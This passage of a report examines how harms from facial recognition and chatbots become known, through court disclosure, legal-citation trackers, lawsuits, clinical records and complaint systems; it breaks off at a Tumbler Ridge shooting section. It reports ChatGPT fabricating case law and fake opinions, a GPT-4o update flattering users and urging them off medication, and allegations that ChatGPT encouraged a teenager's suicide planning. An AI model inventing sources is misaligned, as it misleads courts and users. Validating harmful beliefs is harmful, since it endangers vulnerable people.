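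None of those 16 arrests took place in 2026, but cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in June 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. She spent six months in jail, and the ACLU took up her case with Maryland police in 2026.

Her case also shows how the name of the software can be lost before police open a file. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that somebody had "recognized" her. Burt (2026) reports in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that a lawsuit over an arrest in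 Reno, Nevada, raises similar questions about police reliance on private security systems.

### Why the true number is probably higher

Most defendants in the records that The Washington Post examined in 2024 did not know that police had used facial recognition. Miami police ran 2,500 searches over four years in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only about one in 16 of the people arrested, roughly 12 people, learned about the software. Miami police said some searches had other purposes, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts. Reporters could not reach every defendant.

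Some departments leave facial recognition out of their reports. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, attached a message to search results: "Please do not document this investigative lead." In Louisiana, a detective swore in an affidavit that a "credible source" had pointed him to Quran Reid, when the source was facial recognition. Reid learned this from his lawyer after several days in jail. Defendants who never find out about a match don't know to challenge it, and a journalist looking for wrongful arrests has no reason to open the case file.

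A guilty plea can also end a case before anyone tests the match. After a 2019 robbery in New Jersey, New York police ran the search that led to Francisco Arteaga. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that he was entitled to details of the search, but New York police refused to provide them. Prosecutors reduced the charges, and Arteaga pleaded guilty after four years in jail awaiting trial. He maintains his innocence and says he took the deal to get back to his children. His conviction is therefore weak evidence that the software found the right man.

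Searches that do not lead to an arrest are even harder to trace. Few departments keep records of how they use the software, according to the Post. If officers question someone after a false match and let them go, they may leave no record linking the questioning to the search. Without a national count of searches, nobody can calculate how often they lead to a wrongful arrest.

### What New Jersey must disclose to defendants

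At the start of 2025, only seven states had laws that explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose the use of facial recognition. In New Jersey, the duty comes from the courts. The New Jersey Supreme Court case *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026) concerns a man charged with murder after an informant gave police the nickname and Instagram account of someone seen near the shooting. Police ran the account's profile picture through facial recognition and reported a "positive match" with Miles. Documents that prosecutors later disclosed showed that one search had ranked him eighth of ten candidates.

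Witnesses had identified Miles in photographs, but nobody had identified him as the shooter. Prosecutors argued that the software was irrelevant because they would not use its results at trial, and that the informant's information would have led police to Miles anyway. The court disagreed and held that the defence could use details of the search to question those witnesses, challenge the investigation, or argue that someone else was the killer.

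The state must now disclose which software and database police used and how they used them, including the original and edited probe images and the matches. The court said such basic information would be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. It did not require the state to hand over the source code, but Miles can ask again if he shows a particular need.

Even when defendants have a right to records, no one may be able to find them. When prosecutors asked the New Jersey State Police about the search, the agency found no request related to the case, and the public defender's office said it was "very unclear" where the results had come from. The ruling also helps only people who are charged, because someone police wrongly suspect but never charge would have no criminal case in which to ask for the records.

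### London's published figures

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes results for *live* facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. Officers can then stop the person and check their identity, so they can catch a false alert within minutes.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke briefly to the other six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

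The Met gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. An officer who receives an alert needs a different figure, the share of alerts that are false. If each arrest followed a separate alert, there were at least 962 + 10 = 972 alerts:

| Ten false alerts divided by | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 million faces | 0.0003%, or 1 in 300,000 |
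| 972 alerts, the minimum | 1%, or about 1 in 100 |
| 1,944 alerts, twice the minimum | 0.5%, or about 1 in 200 |

The last row is probably closer to the truth, because Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, says that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Even so, a false alert rate of 0.5–1% is low. That rate also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past the cameras. If only ten of the same three million faces had belonged to people on the list, ten false alerts would have made up at least half of all alerts, while the rate per face would still have been 0.0003%. Neither rate counts people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed.

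Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. The Met called this a very small sample and said any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what proportion of the people scanned were black. If false alerts were random and half of those scanned were black, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve black people about 5% of the time. If a quarter were black, that would happen about 0.04% of the time. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of any bias, but they could be evidence that one exists.

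The police argue that the arrests justify the technology. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls. The Met says that more than 1,000 of the over 1,400 people arrested across all its live deployments have been charged or cautioned. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that police made 173 arrests during a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, which more than 470,000 people passed. The Met plans to expand the cameras to the West End by the end of 2026. The figures show that the technology helps police find people they are looking for, but not how many they would have found without it.

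Big Brother Watch objects that the police are scanning millions of innocent people without a specific law governing the practice. The accuracy figures do not address that objection. They also count an alert as correct if it correctly identifies someone on the watchlist, even if the police had no good reason to put that person there or added an innocent person by mistake.

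## Fabricated citations and compelled disclosure in the courts

A criminal court can order prosecutors to disclose how police found a suspect. In civil lawsuits, courts can similarly order companies, including AI developers, to disclose records, and so bring together records that different parties hold. Judges also see one kind of AI failure directly, when someone cites a court decision that a chatbot made up.

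### From a chatbot to a courtroom

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. Chatbots sometimes invent these decisions, with plausible names, dates and quotations, an error known as a *hallucination*. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which an airline asked a New York court to dismiss an injury claim. As Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers filed copies of the decisions that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

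OpenAI could see a request for case law and the text its model produced, but not the brief, the search that found no such cases, or the fine.

Unlike most harms, a fabricated citation leaves a name that appears in both the court's records and the developer's. The judge attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling. OpenAI could have searched its stored conversations for that name, if it still had them and its privacy rules allowed the search. But according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main US legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first imported the fake opinion's full text from the ruling and added links to its citations, which led to other fake cases.

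### 2,334 decisions

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting these rulings in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. He includes a ruling if it discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some rulings in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

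Most entries involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 US entries in October 2026 and found that 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports a similar worldwide split in April, when 16 of the 1,345 listed incidents involved judges. These figures cannot show which group makes mistakes more often, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI.

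Courts usually treat people without lawyers leniently. Most of those in Charlotin's entries from late April and early May 2026 received only a warning. Lawyers face harsher penalties, but even they often pay nothing. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries and a professional sanction in 116. The dollar amounts, which include opponents' legal fees as well as fines, had a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which a lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 in fees and the court recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

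The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth, which was more than half over. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear if he finds more rulings from recent months.

Earlier models did not improve steadily in tests. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. People have since moved to newer models, so Charlotin could still be right about 2026.

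### Why the database undercounts

A fake citation enters Charlotin's database only if someone checks it, the court mentions it in a ruling and he finds the ruling. Opposing lawyers often do the checking, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. If neither side has a lawyer, the work may fall to an overstretched judge or clerk. Charlotin told the US broadcaster NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found (MPR News, 2025).

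People can also correct mistakes before a judge writes about them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to using AI and filed a corrected brief. The correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants objected again. If the lawyer had fixed everything, the judge might have had no reason to mention the errors.

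State courts are probably underrepresented too. UNC Law Library compared Charlotin's US count with the number of rulings that Lexis and Westlaw had marked with a warning about suspected hallucinations:

| Early June 2026 | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

All three contain far more federal cases than state cases, yet people file the vast majority of US cases in state courts, as Hicks notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Federal filings are in one national system, which makes them much easier to search.

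Subtler errors are more likely to go unnoticed. A chatbot may cite a real case for something the court never decided, and a reader can catch that only by reading the case. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the count of detected errors could fall faster than the actual number.

Automatic checking could help courts find fake citations. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from old briefs and asked GPT-5, with access to legal databases, to find them. It caught 84%, but its scores imply that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. A quarter of the test citations contained a planted error, and errors should be rarer in real filings, so a larger share of the warnings there would be false. Even so, a court that screened every filing would learn what share contained fake citations, which it could not learn by counting rulings.

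Some cases may also be wrongly blamed on AI. In December 2026, Nebraska's highest court found two fictitious citations in a brief. The lawyer could not explain them but denied using generative AI to write the section containing them, and the court did not decide where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed generative AI as the system involved.

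### Why rulings rarely name the model

Of the 587 US lawyer entries that Vaquill examined, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* explains that "Implied" means the court suspected AI but nobody admitted using it. Only 117 entries, or 20%, name a tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

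Even fewer entries give a model version. One that does involves a self-represented plaintiff in a Michigan federal court who submitted a "Legal Analysis Report" from ChatGPT-4o. Judges seldom need this information, because whoever signs a brief is responsible for its citations, whatever software produced them. Lawyers may not know which model they used, since a legal research product can run on another company's model. A developer can therefore learn from the rulings what went wrong, but often not whether its own model was responsible.

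An English case shows that a court can learn much more. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes an assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement possible, to secure the highest sentence. The details of the prompt became known, and the Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

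### How discovery joins separate records

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents, data and answers from the other through a process called *discovery*. If the man with bromide poisoning had sued OpenAI, his lawyers could have requested his conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's lawyers could have requested his medical records. Families who sue over deaths that followed conversations with chatbots can seek the logs in the same way.

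In US federal courts, it usually works like this:

1. The claimant files a complaint with enough facts to survive a request to dismiss it.
2. Each side sends the other a list of what it wants.
3. The other side hands the material over or objects.
4. If they cannot agree, a judge decides whether the material is relevant and whether the burden of producing it is proportionate to the needs of the case.
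5. The judge can limit who sees sensitive material through a *protective order*, and can punish a party that destroys evidence or refuses to comply.

A claimant may have to sue the deployer, such as an employer or insurer, even when the developer has the technical evidence. Courts can order a developer that isn't a party to the lawsuit to provide evidence, but non-parties have stronger protection against such demands.

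Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, examine how these disputes play out. Few AI lawsuits have reached a final judgment, so they also examine older cases about automated decisions. The cases include lawsuits over copyright, health insurance, home insurance and teachers' performance scores. They draw the cases from their own knowledge, a casebook, news reports and legal searches, so the cases illustrate what can happen but not how often.

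Companies resist disclosure by arguing that the claimant doesn't need the evidence, because a general description of the system or the developer's own tests are enough, or because a human made the decision. They also argue that disclosure would cause too much harm or work, by exposing trade secrets or users' private data, or by requiring an expensive search.

Cen and colleagues argue that claimants must show why they need the evidence but often cannot do so without seeing it. Claims often stall before trial for this reason. Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a visa applicant challenged a refusal by immigration officers who used software called Chinook. The government deleted the software's spreadsheets daily, and the court did not order disclosure of the officers' working notes because it considered them irrelevant.

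Court-ordered disclosure has often revealed clear flaws and led to settlements. Teachers in Houston sued over software that scored their performance from students' test results. Their expert received part of the source code under a protective order but still could not reproduce the scores. The school district settled in 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify. In criminal cases, courts refused defendants access to the code of TrueAllele, a DNA program, in 21 of 24 disputes.

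### The case against UnitedHealth

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* is an example of how a company's defence can help the other side. The plaintiffs are elderly patients with private Medicare plans from UnitedHealth, or those patients' families. They allege that the company used a model called nH Predict to decide when to stop paying for care after a hospital stay, overruling the patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth says the model was only a guide and physicians made the decisions.

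That defence could have made the model seem irrelevant and kept its workings out of the case. But UnitedHealth had promised in its policies that physicians would make these decisions. The plaintiffs argued that the company broke this promise if doctors merely approved the model's output, and the court let their breach of contract and bad faith claims proceed.

The plaintiffs put the model's error rate at about 90%, based on denials that were overturned after patients appealed. Few patients appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases, so the error rate across all denials could be much lower. Discovery could provide better evidence. Lawyers could compare the model's predicted discharge dates with the dates payments stopped to see how often physicians departed from its advice. They would also need patients' medical records to judge whether stopping payment was a mistake.

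The same defence can work better in other lawsuits. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners allege that the insurer examined Black customers' claims more harshly. Their complaint cites a survey in which Black policyholders were 39% more likely than white ones to have to submit extra paperwork. State Farm admits using almost two dozen automated or rule-based tools but says that employees decided each claim individually. If the court accepts this, the homeowners may have to sue individually rather than as a group, and each would have to pay to search for a pattern that only shows up across many claims.

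### A proposed test for judges

Cen and colleagues suggest a three-step test for these disputes. A judge would first ask whether the claimant lacks evidence that could prove the claim and that the company controls. The second step compares the request with a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce what the claimant alleges. The request passes if:

*benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access*

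Benefit is roughly what it would cost the claimant to get equivalent access independently. Risk combines the size of the company's possible loss with its likelihood. Suppose letting a claimant query a model has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 2, a ratio of 5. A request for a sample of logs with a benefit of 30 and a risk of 5 would pass, with a ratio of 6, but a request for the whole model with a benefit of 100 and a risk of 50 would fail, with a ratio of 2.

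In the third step, the company could offer a safer alternative, as long as it served the claimant equally well. This test's weakness is that a judge would have to put values on evidence the claimant hasn't seen and on risks that mainly the company understands, so two judges could easily reach different answers about the same request.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The largest known dispute over chat logs arose in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The New York Times and other publishers allege that the company copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT can reproduce them. They asked for users' conversations so they could check how often this happened. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep its output logs, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI challenged the order on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it that June. The court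 lifted this broad preservation requirement in the autumn.

The publishers initially sought 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

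OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. By that estimate, about 2,000 would be relevant, and the publishers' lawyers and experts would also receive nearly 20 million others from people who had never agreed to take part. Removing names may not fully protect these people, since details in what they write can identify them.

Wang rejected the objection in early December. She considered the privacy risk manageable because the sample was a small fraction of all the logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would limit who could see the sample. She also found that conversations without any of the publishers' text could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense, because they show what else people use ChatGPT for. Stein upheld the order in January 2026 and ruled that Wang did not have to choose the least intrusive option.

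The sample suits a copyright claim, because the publishers can search it for their own articles. It would be much less useful for studying injuries, because once OpenAI has removed users' identities, nobody can readily match a conversation to a hospital chart or a death certificate. An injured person who sues can ask for their own conversations, which poses far less risk to anyone else's privacy.

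### What lawsuits leave out

Lawsuits sometimes produce more detailed evidence than any other source, because lawyers can request logs and internal documents and question the people who wrote them. But getting that evidence can take years. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and two years later the parties were still fighting over the chat logs.

Discovery is also expensive. The publishers' lawyers had to search OpenAI's training data on two computers that the company had set up. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when results on one of the machines disappeared, and each side blamed the other. Claimants may also need experts and computing power to interpret what they receive. Few people will pay for this over a $5,000 loss, so lawsuits are likely to reveal more about deaths, serious injuries and large financial losses than about small harms to many people.

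Companies have good reasons to resist some requests. OpenAI complained that the publishers had asked it to confirm or deny nearly 500 million statements about its training data. A broad request can expose trade secrets to competitors or private conversations to strangers, and a claimant with a weak case can use the cost of discovery to push a company into settling. Limits on discovery can protect poorer claimants as well, since a wealthy company can overwhelm them with documents.

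The public may learn little even when discovery succeeds. Lawyers who receive documents under a protective order generally cannot share them, and much of this material never enters the public court file. If the parties settle, they often agree not to discuss the terms or the evidence. The court's docket then shows that the case ended, but not what went wrong or how much the company paid. Detroit's public settlement with Robert Williams was unusual in spelling out what the police had to change.

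Secrecy also distorts which cases become public. A company that finds damaging evidence in its own files has a strong reason to settle before trial, while one with a good defence has more reason to go to trial. The cases that end in a detailed judgment may therefore include too few of the worst failures. The company that settled still has the evidence and can fix its product, but other developers whose products have the same fault may never hear of it.

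## Chatbot crises known to users, families, clinicians and coroners

When someone in distress confides in a chatbot, the developer may hold a more detailed account of their thoughts than their family or doctor does. But the developer usually can't see whether the person then called a friend, went to hospital or died. Relatives, clinicians, police and coroners learn what happened, often without knowing the conversations exist.

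### A million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of three kinds of crisis in a given week. The last column converts these shares to numbers of people, based on the figure of about 800 million weekly users at the time in Newser's *In a Week, 1.2M ChatGPT Users Show Suicidal Intent* (2025).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People |
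|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The first row is 0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million. Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them twice.

These are estimates of what people typed, and nobody examined the users. A novelist's research or a worried parent's question could look like a sign of crisis, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Because these signs are so rare, even a small error rate can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose that 0.1% of users, or 800,000 people, show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector finds 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, it will flag 640,000 people correctly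 and about 560,000 by mistake. The total would match OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million, but nearly half of those people would show no such signs.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed anyone. About 5% of adults in US government surveys say they seriously thought about suicide in the past year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users would have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on them. Some may have talked to ChatGPT instead of a person who could have helped, and others may have had nobody else to talk to.

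OpenAI estimated that an update cut the share of ChatGPT responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80% across these topics. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Better answers probably help users, but OpenAI did not follow users to find out. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations did not follow users either.

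### What Adam Raine's parents found

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn. After he died, his father searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with the chatbot, more than 3,000 pages when printed.

His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations representing them.

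The Raines' complaint also alleges that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The family says that OpenAI never cut off a conversation or alerted anyone. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

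Employees do not necessarily read flagged messages. If reviewers spent one minute a week on each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate, the work would take 20,000 hours a week, or about 500 full-time employees. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing content.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court in November 2025. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also accused the family of quoting the chats selectively and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

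Both sides' counts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue a harmful conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later, it announced plans to send some sensitive conversations to models that follow safety rules more consistently and to let users add trusted contacts, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

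The transcripts can show what ChatGPT wrote. To judge what Adam would have done without it, a court would also need evidence about his health, his life at home and at school, and what else he had read. His family, friends and doctors have much of that evidence.

Judge Ethan Schulman is now handling *Raine v. OpenAI* together with similar cases in San Francisco. In August 2026 he appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

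By December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newest plaintiff is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. Lebanese security forces began examining the boy's devices, but the family says it received no information for three months. The father says he had never worried about his son's use of ChatGPT.

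A central dispute in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which requires them to prove that its design was defective but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If it wins, the families will depend more on negligence, and evidence of what the company's systems flagged and who knew about it will become more important.

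Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following one from Florida in June, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its protections for teenagers, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

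### Clinical notes, inquests and complaints

Few families sue, so researchers have also looked for chatbots in medical records. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, and his colleagues searched for mentions of ChatGPT and other chatbots in the notes that one region's psychiatric service wrote on almost 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. They read the matching notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, most often by reinforcing delusions. Other cases involved suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and mania.

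The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total, a figure that measures something different from OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, though the percentages happen to match. OpenAI used software to look for signs of illness among chatbot users in a single week, while the Danish researchers looked for signs of chatbot use among psychiatric patients over nearly three years.

The Danish figure is probably too low as a measure of harm among these patients. Clinicians would have mentioned a chatbot only if the patient brought it up or they thought to ask, and few had reason to ask in 2022. The study also missed people who never reached psychiatric care. But a note that a patient discussed a delusion with ChatGPT does not prove that ChatGPT made it worse, since people with psychosis often find confirmation of their beliefs in television or ordinary conversation. Checking whether it did would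 require the chats, which the researchers did not have.

Some patients in the Danish study used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness. A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, provides better evidence of benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those who used Therabot, significantly more than in those on the waiting list. However, staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, which does not normally happen when people use ChatGPT.

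In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey relied on existing users' own accounts, so it can't establish how many suicides Replika prevented or caused. Still, such benefits are especially easy to miss, because someone a chatbot talks out of suicide may never appear in a hospital chart or a coroner's file.

Coroners investigate some of the deaths. In England and Wales, a coroner who believes that action could prevent further deaths must write to whoever has the power to take it. The recipient can be a company, such as a chatbot's developer, and has 56 days to reply. The judiciary normally publishes these letters, called *prevention of future deaths reports*. In 2022 a coroner sent one to Meta, Pinterest and other social media companies after an inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had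 viewed large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide.

For a coroner to learn about a chatbot's role, somebody has to unlock the dead person's phone or account, find the conversations and consider them relevant. Molly Russell's inquest took place nearly five years after she died, partly because obtaining data from the companies took so long. A coroner may also decide that a chatbot played a part but not think a report would prevent other deaths. Counting reports that name a chatbot would therefore miss many cases. National death statistics can't identify them either, because there is no standard cause-of-death code for chatbots.

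In the United States, anyone can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. The magazine WIRED obtained 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, filed between its launch in late 2022 and August 2025. Most were ordinary grievances, such as trouble cancelling a subscription, but seven alleged serious psychological harm, including delusions and paranoia. In one, a mother said that ChatGPT had advised her son to stop taking his prescribed medication.

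The mother's complaint describes how her son behaved away from the screen, which OpenAI might not otherwise have learned. But the FTC does not verify every complaint, and few people would think of contacting a consumer agency about a relative's delusions. Someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed a secret truth is also unlikely to complain about it. Seven complaints are enough to justify investigating the problem, but they are almost no use for estimating how common it is.

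### How complaints could become a statistical test

Complaints can be more useful if someone analyses them together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained online that the model flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week.

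Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" during long use of ChatGPT. Their stories did not bring as quick a response. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough count of how many users shared the problem with the update, while Reddit threads seemed more like separate personal stories. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that undoing an update is much easier than fixing a problem that develops over months.

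They propose a more deliberate system called *aggregated individual reporting*. People report bad experiences with a particular AI system, an administrator analyses the reports as they arrive, and certain patterns lead to action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version. The US vaccine safety system already works this way. Doctors noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, but analysis of the combined reports helped establish that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. When they wrote, no such public system was in mainstream use for AI.

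*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) works out the statistics for testing whether a system harms some group more than others. The method compares the group's share of the reports with its share of the users.

Suppose teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users. An administrator wants to test whether they account for more than 15% of reports of harm, or 1.5 times their share of users. A simplified version of the test keeps a running score:

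1. The score starts at 1.
2. Each report about a teenager doubles it. Each report about an adult multiplies it by about 0.82. These numbers come from comparing a 30% share of reports with a 15% share (30 ÷ 15 = 2 and 70 ÷ 85 ≈ 0.82), so the score tends to rise if the real share is closer to 30%.
3. If the score reaches 20, the administrator concludes that the share is above 15%. If it really were 15% or less, the score would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting there.

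If 15 of the first 50 reports concern teenagers, the score is 2¹⁵ × 0.82³⁵, or about 37 if 0.82 is not rounded, which is enough. The administrator can check after every report without raising the risk of a false alarm above 1 in 20. Most ordinary statistical tests don't allow this. Testing many groups at once requires a higher threshold, such as 200 for ten groups.

A large share of reports does not by itself mean a large share of harm, because teenagers or their parents might simply report more readily. Dai and colleagues therefore use this rule:

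*relative risk ≥ overrepresentation in reports ÷ reporting bias*

Relative risk is how often the group suffers harm compared with the average user. Reporting bias is how many reports the group makes per harm compared with the average. If teenagers are overrepresented in reports by a factor of at least 1.5 and their reporting bias is at most 1.25, their risk is at least 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2 times the average. If their reporting bias could be as high as 2, the lower bound falls to 0.75, and the test no longer shows extra risk. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumed limit on reporting bias, which cannot be confirmed from the reports alone.

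When tested on data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had originally revealed the problem. But in both cases the researchers knew who had received the vaccine or applied for a mortgage. With a chatbot, an outsider may not know what share of users are teenagers, and probably nobody knows what share have a history of psychosis. The method also compares groups with the average, so it would not detect a chatbot that harmed everyone equally.

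False reports could also mislead a reporting system. A campaign group or a competitor could submit hundreds. Asking for chat transcripts would make this harder, but it would also discourage people from reporting their most private conversations. Many of the people worst affected cannot report, so a system that accepted reports only from users would miss deaths that relatives could describe.

As administrator, OpenAI could compare reports with its logs and change the model quickly, but it could also ignore or conceal an embarrassing result. An independent group would have more reason to publish but would lack the logs. Dai and colleagues also note that many outside audits end when their funding runs out. As a compromise, developers could give an independent administrator the breakdown of users that the test requires.

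### What OpenAI and the police knew before Tumbler Ridge

Sometimes the developer has a warning that other people need. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before taking her own life. Police said she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

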